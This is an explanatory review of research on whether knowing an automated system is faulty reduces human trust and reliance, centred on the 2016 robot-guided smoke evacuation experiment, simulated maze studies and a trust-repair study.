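# Does knowing that an AI system is faulty make people trust it less? Evidence from emergencies and other high-stakes decisions

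## Trust, reliance and the ways of knowing that a system is faulty

People who use automated systems, such as autopilots, medical decision aids or chatbots, mostly know that these systems make mistakes, but it is less clear whether knowing this changes what they do. Research on trust in automation, which began with pilots and plant operators and now extends to robots and AI advisers, gives conflicting answers. In its best-known experiment, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) filled a corridor with artificial smoke, and people followed a guide robot towards a back exit although they had just seen it lose its way. Other experiments find algorithm aversion: people stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. Some of this conflict reflects how people behave, but some arises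 because researchers measured different things and gave participants quite different kinds of knowledge about the fault.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this literature starts from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define trust as the belief of a person who has put some outcome at risk (the trustor) that the other party (the trustee) will act in a way that reduces the risk. They prefer "risk" to "vulnerability" because a robot can compute risk as the size of a possible loss weighted by its probability. For experiments on faulty machines, the two definitions are much the same, because both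 treat trust as a state of mind, which researchers usually measure by asking participants about it.

Reliance means acting on what the system says or does. Lee and See borrow a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Trust is near the middle of that chain, so other factors can still affect whether it leads to action. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may not be worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

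Trust and reliance can also differ in the other direction, when a person distrusts a system but still uses it. Wagner and colleagues describe an online experiment in which participants had to find their way out of a virtual maze. They earned about $2 for taking part and up to $1 more for getting out quickly, and they could choose to have a robot guide them. After the robot had guided them badly, people tended to report that they trusted it less, yet many chose it again for a second maze. In their comments, those who had lost trust explained that they considered a poor guide better than no guide. Researchers could therefore have reported either a loss of trust or largely intact trust, depending on whether they looked only at the questionnaires or only at the choices.

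How researchers measure reliance also affects what they find. The simplest measure is the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the system, which *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes as a "reliance rate". This measure also counts people who would have reached the same answer alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the switch rate, which is how often people who have already answered change their answer after seeing that the AI's is different. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures intended reliance, which is how willing people say they would be to rely on a system in later tasks. Because this is a statement about future behaviour, it is closer to trust than to reliance.

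Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, treat a person's observed decision to use a system as a proxy for trust, but they acknowledge that even this proxy is imperfect. For example, drivers can get used to a red warning light and keep driving without ever considering whether the car is still sound.

### Calibration, overtrust and automation bias

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's ability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The literature calls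 the corresponding behaviours misuse (relying on automation inappropriately) and disuse (rejecting its capabilities).

Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. When resolution is low, a large drop in what a system can do produces only a small drop in trust. This matters for anyone who has just learned of a fault, because a person whose trust was well calibrated when the system was good can badly overtrust it once it has deteriorated.

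Writers on robots use "overtrust" more loosely. Ullrich and colleagues apply it to anyone who seems to trust a system, "or at least uses" it, beyond its capabilities. They also cite a narrower definition, in which an overtrusting person misunderstands the risk by underestimating the possible loss, the chance of a mistake, or both. In the maze, a participant who knew that the robot was a bad guide and used it anyway did not misunderstand the risk, so the narrower definition does not apply, but an observer using the broader one might well call the choice overtrust. Because both usages are common, "overtrust" can mean either excessive trust or excessive reliance, and readers have to check which of them the researchers measured.

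Automation bias is the related tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. Researchers call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A doctor who accepts a computer's diagnosis when a laboratory result contradicts it makes an error of commission, and may do so even while knowing how often the computer is generally right. Complacency refers to poor monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Not every author keeps to these distinctions. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, for example, uses "automation bias" to mean over-reliance, or trusting a system completely without checking its results.

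### What a person can know about a fault

To say that someone "knew the system was faulty" can mean at least five things.

| Kind of awareness | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | A notice under a chatbot's answer that it can make mistakes | How often it errs, and whether this answer is wrong |
| Stated error rate | A user learns that a decision aid is wrong in 30% of cases | Which cases |
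| Earlier error | A guide robot circles in the wrong room on the way to a meeting | Whether the mistake was a one-off, and whether it bears on the next task |
| Report of a breakdown | An experimenter announces that the robot has broken down | Whether it works again, and which functions the fault affected |
| Error at the moment of decision | The robot points to a dark room that furniture blocks | Very little about this instruction |

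The robot examples all come from one project. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the researchers who ran the smoke experiment used each example with some of their volunteers. A single headline result can therefore cover people who knew rather different things about the robot.

There is evidence that the differences matter. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments with laypeople, varying a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants then observed in practice. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often they revised a prediction to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with what people observed. An experiment that only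 tells people a system's accuracy therefore cannot show how they would treat the same figure after using the system for a week.

Information that changes a belief does not necessarily change behaviour to the same degree. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) compared the effects of a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in its predictions. Confidence significantly affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had a larger effect on their willingness to follow its predictions. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy. People understood the figure better, but their reliance on the system did not necessarily improve.

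We therefore can't infer the effects of one kind of awareness from studies of another. People who disregard a notice that a chatbot can be wrong may still react sharply to a wrong answer they catch themselves. Similarly, a person who forgives a system's earlier error would not necessarily follow its directions into a blocked room.

### When reliance is excessive

Following a faulty system is often sensible, because a system that fails regularly can still do better than the person would alone. Any claim that people rely too much on a system needs a standard that accounts for this.

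Let r be the chance that the system is right and q the chance that the person succeeds without it. If failure is equally bad either way, following the system is reasonable when r exceeds q. Suppose a guide fails 30% of the time, so r is 0.7. Someone lost in an unfamiliar building, with an even chance of finding the way out unaided, has a q of 0.5 and should follow the guide even after learning its failure rate. Someone who came in by a door a few metres away and remembers where it is has a q close to 1, so learning the failure rate gives that person good reason to stop following the guide. If an experimenter tells both people the failure rate and both keep following, only the second is making a mistake.

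When the losses differ, each chance of failure has to carry its own cost. Write F for the loss if one follows and the system is wrong, and A for the loss if one goes alone and fails. Following is then reasonable when

(1 − r) × F < (1 − q) × A.

If r is 0.7 and q is 0.5, this holds as long as F is less than about 1.7 times A. If a guide might lead people into the fire, and the alternative is only leaving late, the guide can fail this test even though it is right more often than they are.

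Sometimes people can check on a system instead of relying on it, which nearly always works but means giving something up. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 participants to imagine a four-week safari holiday, with a robot at home feeding the cat. Each day they could go on an excursion out of telephone range, or make a dull car trip to a village from which they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. Suppose that one unnoticed failure would kill the cat, which is harsher than in the experiment, and that the owner values the cat as much as a hundred excursions. The excursion is then worth the risk only if the robot works on more than 99% of days, so the owner should check even a robot that works on 98% of them.

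When applying the standard, r should be the chance that the system is right on this occasion, given everything the person can see. The system's long-run accuracy is only a starting point for estimating r. If a robot with an excellent record points to a blocked doorway, r is near zero for that instruction. A lit exit sign in the other direction lowers r and raises q. Both numbers must reflect what the person could know when choosing, so the fact that the system turned out to be wrong does not show that the person relied on it too much.

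The standard also separates two mistakes that look the same to an observer. A person may follow a bad guide because they overestimate the guide (r too high) or underestimate the alternatives (q too low). Only the first mistake is overtrust in the narrow sense. A warning about the guide addresses that mistake but not the second.

### How far one error should move a belief

In most experiments on earlier errors, participants see a system make one or a few mistakes, and researchers then measure whether the participants' trust or reliance changes. The expected size of the change depends on what participants already believed about the system and how firmly they believed it.

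A Beta distribution is a convenient way to work this out. Wagner and colleagues mention it among existing models of trust as a way to represent an agent's reliability. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior describes an opinion about an unknown success rate as if it came from remembering *a* successes and *b* failures. The expected success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new success adds one to *a*, and each new failure adds one to *b*.

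Someone with a Beta(9,1) prior expects the system to work 90% of the time, as if they had seen nine successes and one failure. After one more failure, they have in effect seen nine successes in eleven trials, and their expectation falls to 82%. Someone with a Beta(1,1) prior expects the system to work 50% of the time, as if they had seen only one success and one failure. After one more failure, their expectation falls to 33%, or one success in three trials.

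If each person has a 0.5 chance of being right unaided, the one with the stronger prior should still follow the system after the error (0.82 against 0.5), while the one with the weaker prior should stop (0.33 against 0.5). Both responses are reasonable, even though both people saw the same mistake. It would take eight failures in a row to bring the first person's estimate down to 0.5. If the same initial estimate rested on ten times as much experience, a Beta(90,10) prior, a single failure would lower it only from 0.90 to 0.89. So continuing to follow a system after seeing it make an error does not by itself show that a person ignored the error.

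This reasoning does not justify following faulty machines in general. Few people have ever met a guide robot, so someone who brings nine remembered successes to the first encounter must be drawing on experience with lifts, navigation apps and other machines that may have little in common with it. A good record also does not guarantee that reliance is justified. A Beta(1,1) prior followed by 21 faultless days, roughly the run that the cat owners had before the feeder began to fail, gives an expected success rate of 22/23, or about 0.96. That estimate is high and follows from the evidence, but it is below the 0.99 that the imagined owner needed. Ullrich and colleagues found that trust rose rapidly over such a run and that participants checked less and less.

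The arithmetic also assumes that every trial is of the same kind and has the same chance of failure. An announcement that the robot has broken down is a reason to think that the machine has changed. If it has, its earlier successes are little evidence of how it will perform now, and counting the announcement as one more failure would understate its importance. Counting an error in a different task as a failure could instead overstate the error's importance. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a system's separate functions. A person with this kind of trust might see a robot steer badly and still rely on its map of the exits. Whether that is wise depends on whether the steering and the map share a cause of failure, which the user can rarely know.

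### When a situation involves trust at all

All of this presupposes that the person is deciding whether to trust. Wagner and colleagues set out conditions for that, using game theory's way of listing what each party gains or loses under each combination of choices. Their standard illustration is the trust fall, a game in which one person leans backwards and another is supposed to catch them. The trustor must act without knowing what the trustee will do. Beyond that, the framework has four conditions:

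1. If the trustor takes the trusting action, the result depends on what the trustee does. Someone who leans back gets caught or hits the floor.
2. If the trustor declines, the result does not depend on the trustee. Someone who stays upright is safe either way.
3. For the trustor, trust that the trustee honours is worth more than not trusting, and not trusting is worth more than trust that the trustee breaks.
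4. The trustor believes, with sufficiently high probability, that the trustee will honour the trust.

In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette work through an investment game in which the trustee receives three times whatever the investor puts in. An investor with 10 units can keep them, or hand them over and end up with 15 if the trustee splits the proceeds evenly and 0 if the trustee keeps everything. The values run 15, 10, 0, as the third condition requires. The paper doesn't specify the threshold in the fourth condition, but for an investor who cares only about the average return, investing pays when 15 times the probability of an even split exceeds 10, which means a probability above two thirds.

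Comparing r with q is the same calculation. If getting out counts as 1 and failing to get out counts as 0, following the guide is worth r on average and going alone is worth q, so it is better to follow the guide when r is larger. The third condition then requires q to be between 0 and 1, because following the guide can't improve on a q of 1 or do worse than a q of 0, however bad the guide is.

To test whether these conditions match ordinary judgement, the researchers turned them into short stories and asked 128 people whether a character's choice indicated trust. The answers correlated with the conditions' predictions at 0.59. When a story met the conditions, 93% of answers agreed that it involved trust. Agreement with the framework was lower, at 66%, for stories that did not meet them. The 2018 paper gives that figure in one place for all such stories and in another only for those in which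 the character had no control over the outcome. Either way, about a third of these answers went against the framework, so people evidently sometimes saw trust where its conditions were not met.

The second condition implies that the person has a real choice, and Wagner and colleagues add that the person must recognise it. They concede that this is a matter of degree, since someone under strong social pressure to lean back may feel that there is no other option. If a person follows a robot past a marked exit without noticing the exit, they see no alternative, so their decision to follow is almost no evidence of how reliable the robot seemed to them. An onlooker who sees the exit will still take the decision as a sign of trust.

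## The smoke-filled building experiment of 2016

The experiment began as an attempt to repeat a simulation with a real robot in a real building. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had already run evacuations on a computer screen in which many people stopped following a robot that had guided them badly. With two graduate assistants, Wenchen Li and Robert Allen, they then staged an evacuation in a corridor. They expected the same result because, as Wagner and colleagues explain, a robot that has just gone astray should seem a riskier guide, but in the main study everyone followed it when the alarm went off.

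### From the entrance to the alarm

According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and asked them to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The volunteers came from Georgia Tech, received $10 each and heard nothing beforehand about an emergency, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) identified the robot as a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research platform.

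A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Roboticists call this a Wizard-of-Oz design because participants believe the machine is acting by itself. The team staged the robot's mistakes and could therefore decide which participants saw them.

Each volunteer followed the robot to a conference room. It led some of them there directly, but with others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice before leading them to the right one. In the conference room, with the door closed, the volunteers completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteers had come in through this hallway.

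When a volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through, marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

The robot in the main study pointed to a real exit. Half of the participants had seen it make an error earlier, but when they had to choose an exit, the only visible evidence against the robot was that its directions conflicted with the exit signs. Participants in the corridor could not tell whether the back exit was worse than the front door.

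### Who followed, and after which fault

In the main study, the robot led 13 of the 26 participants directly to the room and the other 13 by the detour. All 26 followed it in the emergency. Robinette said in the institute's announcement that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot, which is true of these 26 but not of all 42.

Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 30 people started the experiment, but that the researchers dropped two for unrelated reasons and two more stayed in the room, which left the 26. The two who stayed presumably never had to choose between the robot and the exit signs, so leaving them out is defensible. Counting them as refusals would make the result 26 out of 28, or 93%.

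Once everyone had followed, the researchers tried more serious failures on another 16 people. Wagner's slides list three new conditions and give the group size for two of them, which leaves five people for the third.

| Condition | People | What they knew about the fault | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 13 | Nothing had gone wrong | All followed |
| Detour | 13 | The robot had gone into the wrong room and circled twice | All followed |
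| Broken robot | 5 | The robot had stopped, and an experimenter had announced a breakdown | See below |
| Immobilised robot | 5 | The robot could not move | See below |
| Incorrect guidance | 6 | The robot was pointing to a dark room that furniture blocked | See below |

Only combined figures are available for the last three conditions. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited with it for further instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, so of the 16 in the last three conditions, 11 followed it, 2 waited and 3 left by the marked exit.

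The dark room was the closest the experiment came to an instruction that people could see was wrong. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports in its abstract that most people in this condition did not choose to leave safely the way they had come in. That means at least four of the six, but they did not necessarily head for the dark room, because two people in the exploratory groups waited beside the robot. If both were in the dark-room group, as few as two of the six may have obeyed the robot. The Georgia Tech Research Institute announcement is more cautious than many retellings and states only that "some" participants still followed the instructions in such cases.

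The published totals also differ slightly. Altogether, 29 people had seen the robot fail or heard that it had failed, 13 in the main study and 16 in the exploratory groups. Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of them (93%) "followed or stood by" the robot. Robinette's tally gives 26 (90%), because all three people who left by the marked exit must belong to this group. One of the two counts must be off by one. Including people who "stood by" the robot makes a larger difference, because a person who waits next to a robot isn't acting on its directions. Counting only those who went where it pointed gives 24 out of 29, or 83%.

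The difference between the two parts of the experiment gets less attention than the headline result. No one refused to follow the robot after the detour or the direct route, but 5 of the 16 people who met the more serious failures did something other than follow. If the conditions made no difference, the chance that all five would be among those 16 is about 0.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the exploratory conditions afterwards, and the groups might have differed in other ways. Still, it fits the institute's statement that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The dark room can't account for everyone who left by the marked exit, though. At most two of the six people in that group can have done so, which means at least one of the three came from the broken or immobilised conditions.

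### What 13 out of 13 can show

A perfect score from 13 people is compatible with a fair amount of refusal in the wider population. The usual exact 95% confidence interval finds the lowest true rate of following, *p*, at which an unbroken run of 13 would still happen 2.5% of the time. That means solving

*p*¹³ = 0.025,

which gives a *p* of about 0.75. Among people who have seen such a detour, as many as one in four might therefore refuse to follow. Treating the 26 participants as a single group raises the lower limit to about 87%, but this assumes that the detour made no difference, which is the point in dispute.

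The comparison between the two groups of 13 is weaker still. If seeing the detour made one person in ten refuse to follow, all 13 people in the detour group would still follow in about a quarter of such experiments, because 0.9¹³ is about 0.25. With everyone in the direct-route group following, a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level) would have detected a difference only if at least five of the 13 people in the detour group had refused.

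The measure is also limited to whether people followed the robot, and everyone in both groups did. The detour could have considerably reduced people's trust without making anyone walk the other way. A finer measure, such as how long people hesitated before following, might have shown a difference between the groups.

The experiment is more informative about large effects. In the same team's simulated emergencies, a single failure cut the share of people who followed by about half. If the detour had had the same effect in the corridor, the probability of 13 people in a row following would have been about 1 in 8,000. The result therefore rules out a drop that large for people like these in a situation like this, but a small or moderate drop is still possible.

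### What the participants said

Most participants told the researchers that they had recognised the robot's earlier mistake. This is hard to reconcile with one explanation Wagner offered when the study came out, that people seem to believe such systems never make mistakes. They had watched this robot make one a few minutes earlier. If they held a false belief about it, that belief must have been narrower, for example that the robot would do better in an emergency.

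In the questionnaire, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they had trusted it. (This could be 21 of the 26 people in the main study or 34 of all 42.) Wagner and colleagues think people inferred afterwards that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. If so, their answers are not evidence of trust independent of their behavior. Measuring trust between the detour and the alarm would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether people lost confidence in the robot but followed it anyway.

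Many participants had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. They may have gone where it pointed because no other route occurred to them. If so, they did not meet Wagner and colleagues' condition for trust, that a person recognises they have a choice.

Others did not feel they were taking a risk. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and some said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. According to Wagner's slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism on questionnaires, although their scores on a confusion scale changed noticeably. This suggests that they were unsure what was going on but did not think their lives depended on it.

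In their 2018 article, Wagner, Robinette and Howard concede that whether trust was actually involved in these decisions is "open to debate". All three also co-wrote the 2016 paper, which has "overtrust" in its title.

### Objections to the design

Schneier (2016) reported the findings on his security blog in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, and the comments below the post contain most of the relevant objections to the result. The researchers had raised or later conceded some of these points.

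One commenter argued that the robot was labeled for emergencies, so its failure at a non-emergency task, walking someone to a meeting, may be poor evidence of how it will perform in a fire. He would have preferred an experiment with two staged emergencies, in which the robot misled people in the first. Another reader replied that both tasks consist of leading a person from one place to another, and that a robot that can't do this in ordinary conditions shouldn't be trusted to do it in an emergency. A third pointed out that people have come to accept that navigation apps get some routes right and others badly wrong.

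Wagner and colleagues consider the possibility that participants saw no connection between the two tasks. They reply that most participants recognised the mistake and followed the robot anyway. This does not answer the objection, because people can notice a mistake and still think it has no bearing on the next task. The detour was also a mild failure, since the robot did eventually reach the right room. A participant might reasonably have judged the robot slow and odd rather than unable to find its way.

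The label on the robot's side may have contributed. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) reports that when the team tested designs for the robot, seemingly trivial additions such as signs could change how people responded. But the label was the same for every participant, so the experiment cannot show how much it mattered.

One reader raised a related doubt, suggesting that people who heard that the robot had broken down might have thought somebody had repaired it before they had to choose whether to follow it. An experimenter had stepped in and taken charge, and the robot was giving directions again when the alarm sounded. This objection applies less to the dark-room condition, because a repaired robot would not point people towards a blocked room.

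The location of the smoke is a different problem. The researchers put the smoke in the hallway that led back to the entrance, and as a commenter observed, people learn from childhood to keep out of smoke and look for a clear way out. The researchers call the entrance the safe exit, but a participant who opened the door and saw smoke in that hallway had some reason to doubt that it was safe.

Under the rule from the previous section, someone who had no prior opinion about guide robots, and who counts the walk as one failure (the detour) and one success (the arrival), would put the robot's chance of being right at one half. If the two possible failures are equally bad, it is reasonable for that person to follow the robot whenever the way back through the smoke seems to have a less than even chance of working. Some participants probably did judge the way back to be that risky, although few can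 have worked through the comparison, given how many never noticed the sign.

Wagner's slides cite findings from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, and the institute's announcement adds that people sometimes ignore nearby emergency exits in favour of a familiar entrance. We might therefore expect many of the 26 to have turned back towards the front door without the robot, so it probably influenced where people went. But the experiment had no comparison group that left the same smoke-filled building without a robot, so we don't know how many would have gone to the back exit anyway.

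Several readers doubted that the participants believed the fire was real. People who volunteer for a study know that the researchers will not let them get hurt, and they might be suspicious if a robot identified as an emergency guide appears shortly before the first emergency anyone has seen in the building. One reader said he would have followed the robot just to complete the scenario. Another, who had watched the video, saw none of the usual signs of an evacuation, such as other people leaving and wardens directing them.

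The researchers acknowledge the problem. Ethics boards will not let them put people in real danger, and the 2021 article concedes that if a staged emergency fails to convince participants, the data may not be valid. It adds that such experiments have to end within a few days because word of a sham emergency can spread quickly around a university. The 2018 article responds that participants followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic. But this is weak evidence, since everybody in the main study followed the robot and no difference between believers and doubters could have appeared. The low realism scores also suggest that there were few believers to compare.

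Knowing that they were safe can explain why participants had little to lose by following the robot, but not why they all followed it. A person who feels safe can just as easily walk back to the front door. Nobody could be physically harmed in the simulated emergencies either, yet many people there abandoned the robot. Disbelief could therefore explain the result only through something that was present in the corridor but absent from the on-screen simulations. One possibility is a wish to cooperate with experimenters a few metres away.

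The sample is also narrow, since all the participants came from one technical university and most were students. They may have been more familiar with robots than other people, which could make them either more forgiving of a robot's mistakes or quicker to see its limits. The researchers said in 2016 that they wanted to find out whether the response differs with education and demographics. Wagner (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, still listed the effect of people's prior attitudes to automation as speculative.

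Schneier asked how the robot would compare with other authority figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit, a woman in a business suit or an obviously panicky student. One of his readers wanted a control group in which human guides made the same mistakes as the robot. Another guessed that a flashing sign reading "THIS WAY" would have worked just as well.

The experiment did not test whether people would have treated a person or a sign any differently, which is probably its most serious limitation as evidence about trust in machines. It shows that people in a smoky corridor will go where a bright, conspicuous guide directs them, even if they have seen it lose its way. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure, but that explanation would apply at least as well to a human in uniform.

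### Later tests with physical robots

No one appears to have published a replication of the central comparison, in which some participants see a physical robot fail, others see it succeed, and all then decide whether to follow it out of a building. Few groups could attempt one. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) note in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that relatively few groups are developing robot emergency guides and that tests during real emergencies are not practical.

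The 2021 article on robot-guided evacuation identifies only one experiment outside Wagner's own research in which people evacuated with a physical robot. In that 2015 study by Boukas and colleagues, the robot shortened evacuation times, but only about 12% of evacuees followed its guidance. The study modelled crowd movement and was not designed to test what people do after a robot makes an error, so this figure doesn't contradict the Georgia Tech result. It does suggest that nearly everyone followed the robot in the corridor because of the circumstances, perhaps including that each participant was alone and had nobody else to follow.

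The closest later experiment comes from Wagner's laboratory, which had by then moved to Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a robot experiment. A robot then offered to lead participants to a distant and less familiar exit. Some participants were alone and others in groups, and the researchers compared two ways of guiding them, one of which used several robots.

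The researchers tested 112 people and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so it probably leaves out a few participants. The result supports one part of the 2016 finding with a much larger sample: most people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit when an alarm goes off. The researchers describe no earlier error by the robot, so the result is not evidence about the other part, that people follow a robot even after it has made a mistake. If anything, it makes the behaviour of the 2016 detour group less surprising, since nearly everyone follows a guide robot that has shown no fault. The question is how far a fault lowers that figure.

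*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), a smaller analysis from the same laboratory, used video of 14 people in a physical evacuation to predict how evacuees move when they follow a robot. It does not test how they respond to the robot's mistakes.

In 2021, the laboratory described the results of its attempts to check simulations against physical experiments as mixed. Wagner has since turned to virtual reality, hoping to create emergencies that feel more threatening than a maze on a screen and are easier to stage than a corridor full of smoke. The untested influences listed in his 2022 paper include the reason for the emergency and the robot's resemblance to a human.

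## Simulated evacuations in which people did stop following

The Georgia Tech team expected refusals in the corridor experiment because of the results of on-screen evacuations. Those evacuations differed from the corridor experiment in several ways, but one was similar enough to rule out some of the obvious explanations for the different result.

### Two mazes, one for money and one for survival

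Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant had to find the way out of two virtual mazes that looked like offices, and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide them. An efficient robot led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, a circuitous robot took about 90 seconds, and an incorrect robot went to a corner with no exit and stopped. The robot performed the same way in both mazes, but participants did not know this.

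The researchers had trouble finding failures that people would recognise. In pilot studies, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall, and participants did not realise it was stuck. The researchers dropped these versions, so their results apply to failures that most people notice.

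The cash bonus in the first experiment stayed at $1 for 30 seconds, then shrank to zero by 90 seconds. The researchers told participants that people with a good robot typically earned about $1, people with a bad robot nothing, and people without a robot about 50 cents. Of the 106 participants, 85% chose the robot for the first maze. The researchers then compared 30 users of each type of robot.

After a failure, the share of people who said they had trusted the robot fell by 53 points, to 40%, but the share who used it fell by only 30 points. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed, 42 (70%) chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 (83%) who had an efficient robot. This 13-point gap was not statistically significant, although with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 30 points. The gap was small partly because five people gave up the efficient robot, and three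 of them wanted to try the maze by themselves.

Participants were asked whether they had trusted the robot after each maze, so hindsight may have lowered the trust figure for the second maze. By then, anyone who had used a bad robot twice had seen it fail twice. The effect of hindsight was not overwhelming, though, since about 93% said they had trusted the robot in the first maze even though they had just watched it fail.

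In the second experiment, the incentive was simulated survival instead of the bonus. The researchers asked 129 new participants to act as they would in a real emergency and told them that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The instructions added that about half of people survived without a robot. This time 70% chose the robot at the start, and many participants wrote that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. After the robot failed, about half stopped using it, compared with one person in 30 after it performed well. Reported trust again fell by 53 points, but this time use of the robot also fell.

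Robinette and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to the stakes, and Wagner and colleagues later wrote that the prospect of losing money often does not make participants think about risk. That is plausible, but the second experiment also gave the robot waving arms and emergency signs, called the maze a "building" in the instructions, and allowed less time. Among people whose robot had failed, the difference was also smaller than the overall comparison suggests. About 70% of them used it again when money was at stake and about 50% when survival was. The rest of the contrast comes from people with a good robot, who were more likely to keep using it in the emergency.

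Neither experiment found a significant difference between the circuitous robot and the incorrect one. The researchers conclude that people care only about whether a robot failed, not how. However, the two failures had similar consequences for participants. A 90-second route used up the whole bonus in the first experiment and was too slow for participants to survive in the second. Fewer people might have stopped following a robot that wasted only ten seconds.

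### Why some people kept the failed robot

After each maze, participants explained their choice in writing. The table counts the reasons given by people who used a robot again after it had failed, based on the researchers' summaries. The summaries leave out some comments, and some people gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Money at stake | Survival at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
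| The robot did better than they would alone | 9 | 8 |
| It would do better this time | 6 | 6 |
| They had not realised that it did badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly | 0 | 2 |

Most of these people knew about the failure. The instructions implied that people did better alone than with a bad guide, so those who thought the robot was better than no help went against the instructions. But someone who is poor at mazes could reasonably have disagreed with them.

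Some participants may have kept following the failed robot out of curiosity about what it would do next, since dying in a simulation has no real consequences. If they would behave more cautiously in a real fire, the survival maze overstates how many people would keep following a failed robot. Participants did take the task fairly seriously, however, and almost all of those who failed to survive the first round vowed to survive the second. Most of those who stopped following the failed robot wrote that it had done badly, and one said they had trusted it only to *not* find the exit.

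### A detour in a virtual office

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, describes an experiment much more like the corridor experiment than the mazes were. In the mazes, people escaped twice and knew that the first robot had failed them in an escape. In this study, a robot led each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. Participants said whether it had done a good job, then read that a fire alarm was sounding, that they would not survive unless they got out quickly, and that they could take any path they wished.

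They had 30 seconds. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while signs pointed to another exit about the same distance away. They could also go back to the main entrance. Among the 56 people whom the robot had led directly to the meeting room, 71% followed it in the emergency. Among the 58 who had taken the detour, only 24% did. This 47-point gap is as large as the one in the survival maze, although the detour had only delayed people a little.

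The experiment mainly tested whether a robot can get people to follow it again after a mistake. In six more groups, the robot took the detour and then displayed a speech bubble, which was blank for one group. As soon as they reached the meeting room, one group saw an apology for taking so long and another saw a promise to be a better guide "next time". Neither message significantly increased the number of people who followed the robot. Two other groups saw nearly the same apology or promise during the emergency, with "next time" changed to "this time", and both followed the robot about as often as people whose robot had made no mistake. The last group saw "This exit is closer" during the emergency, which also worked.

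Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" is about something already happening. The late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the early and late apologies could have been due to chance.

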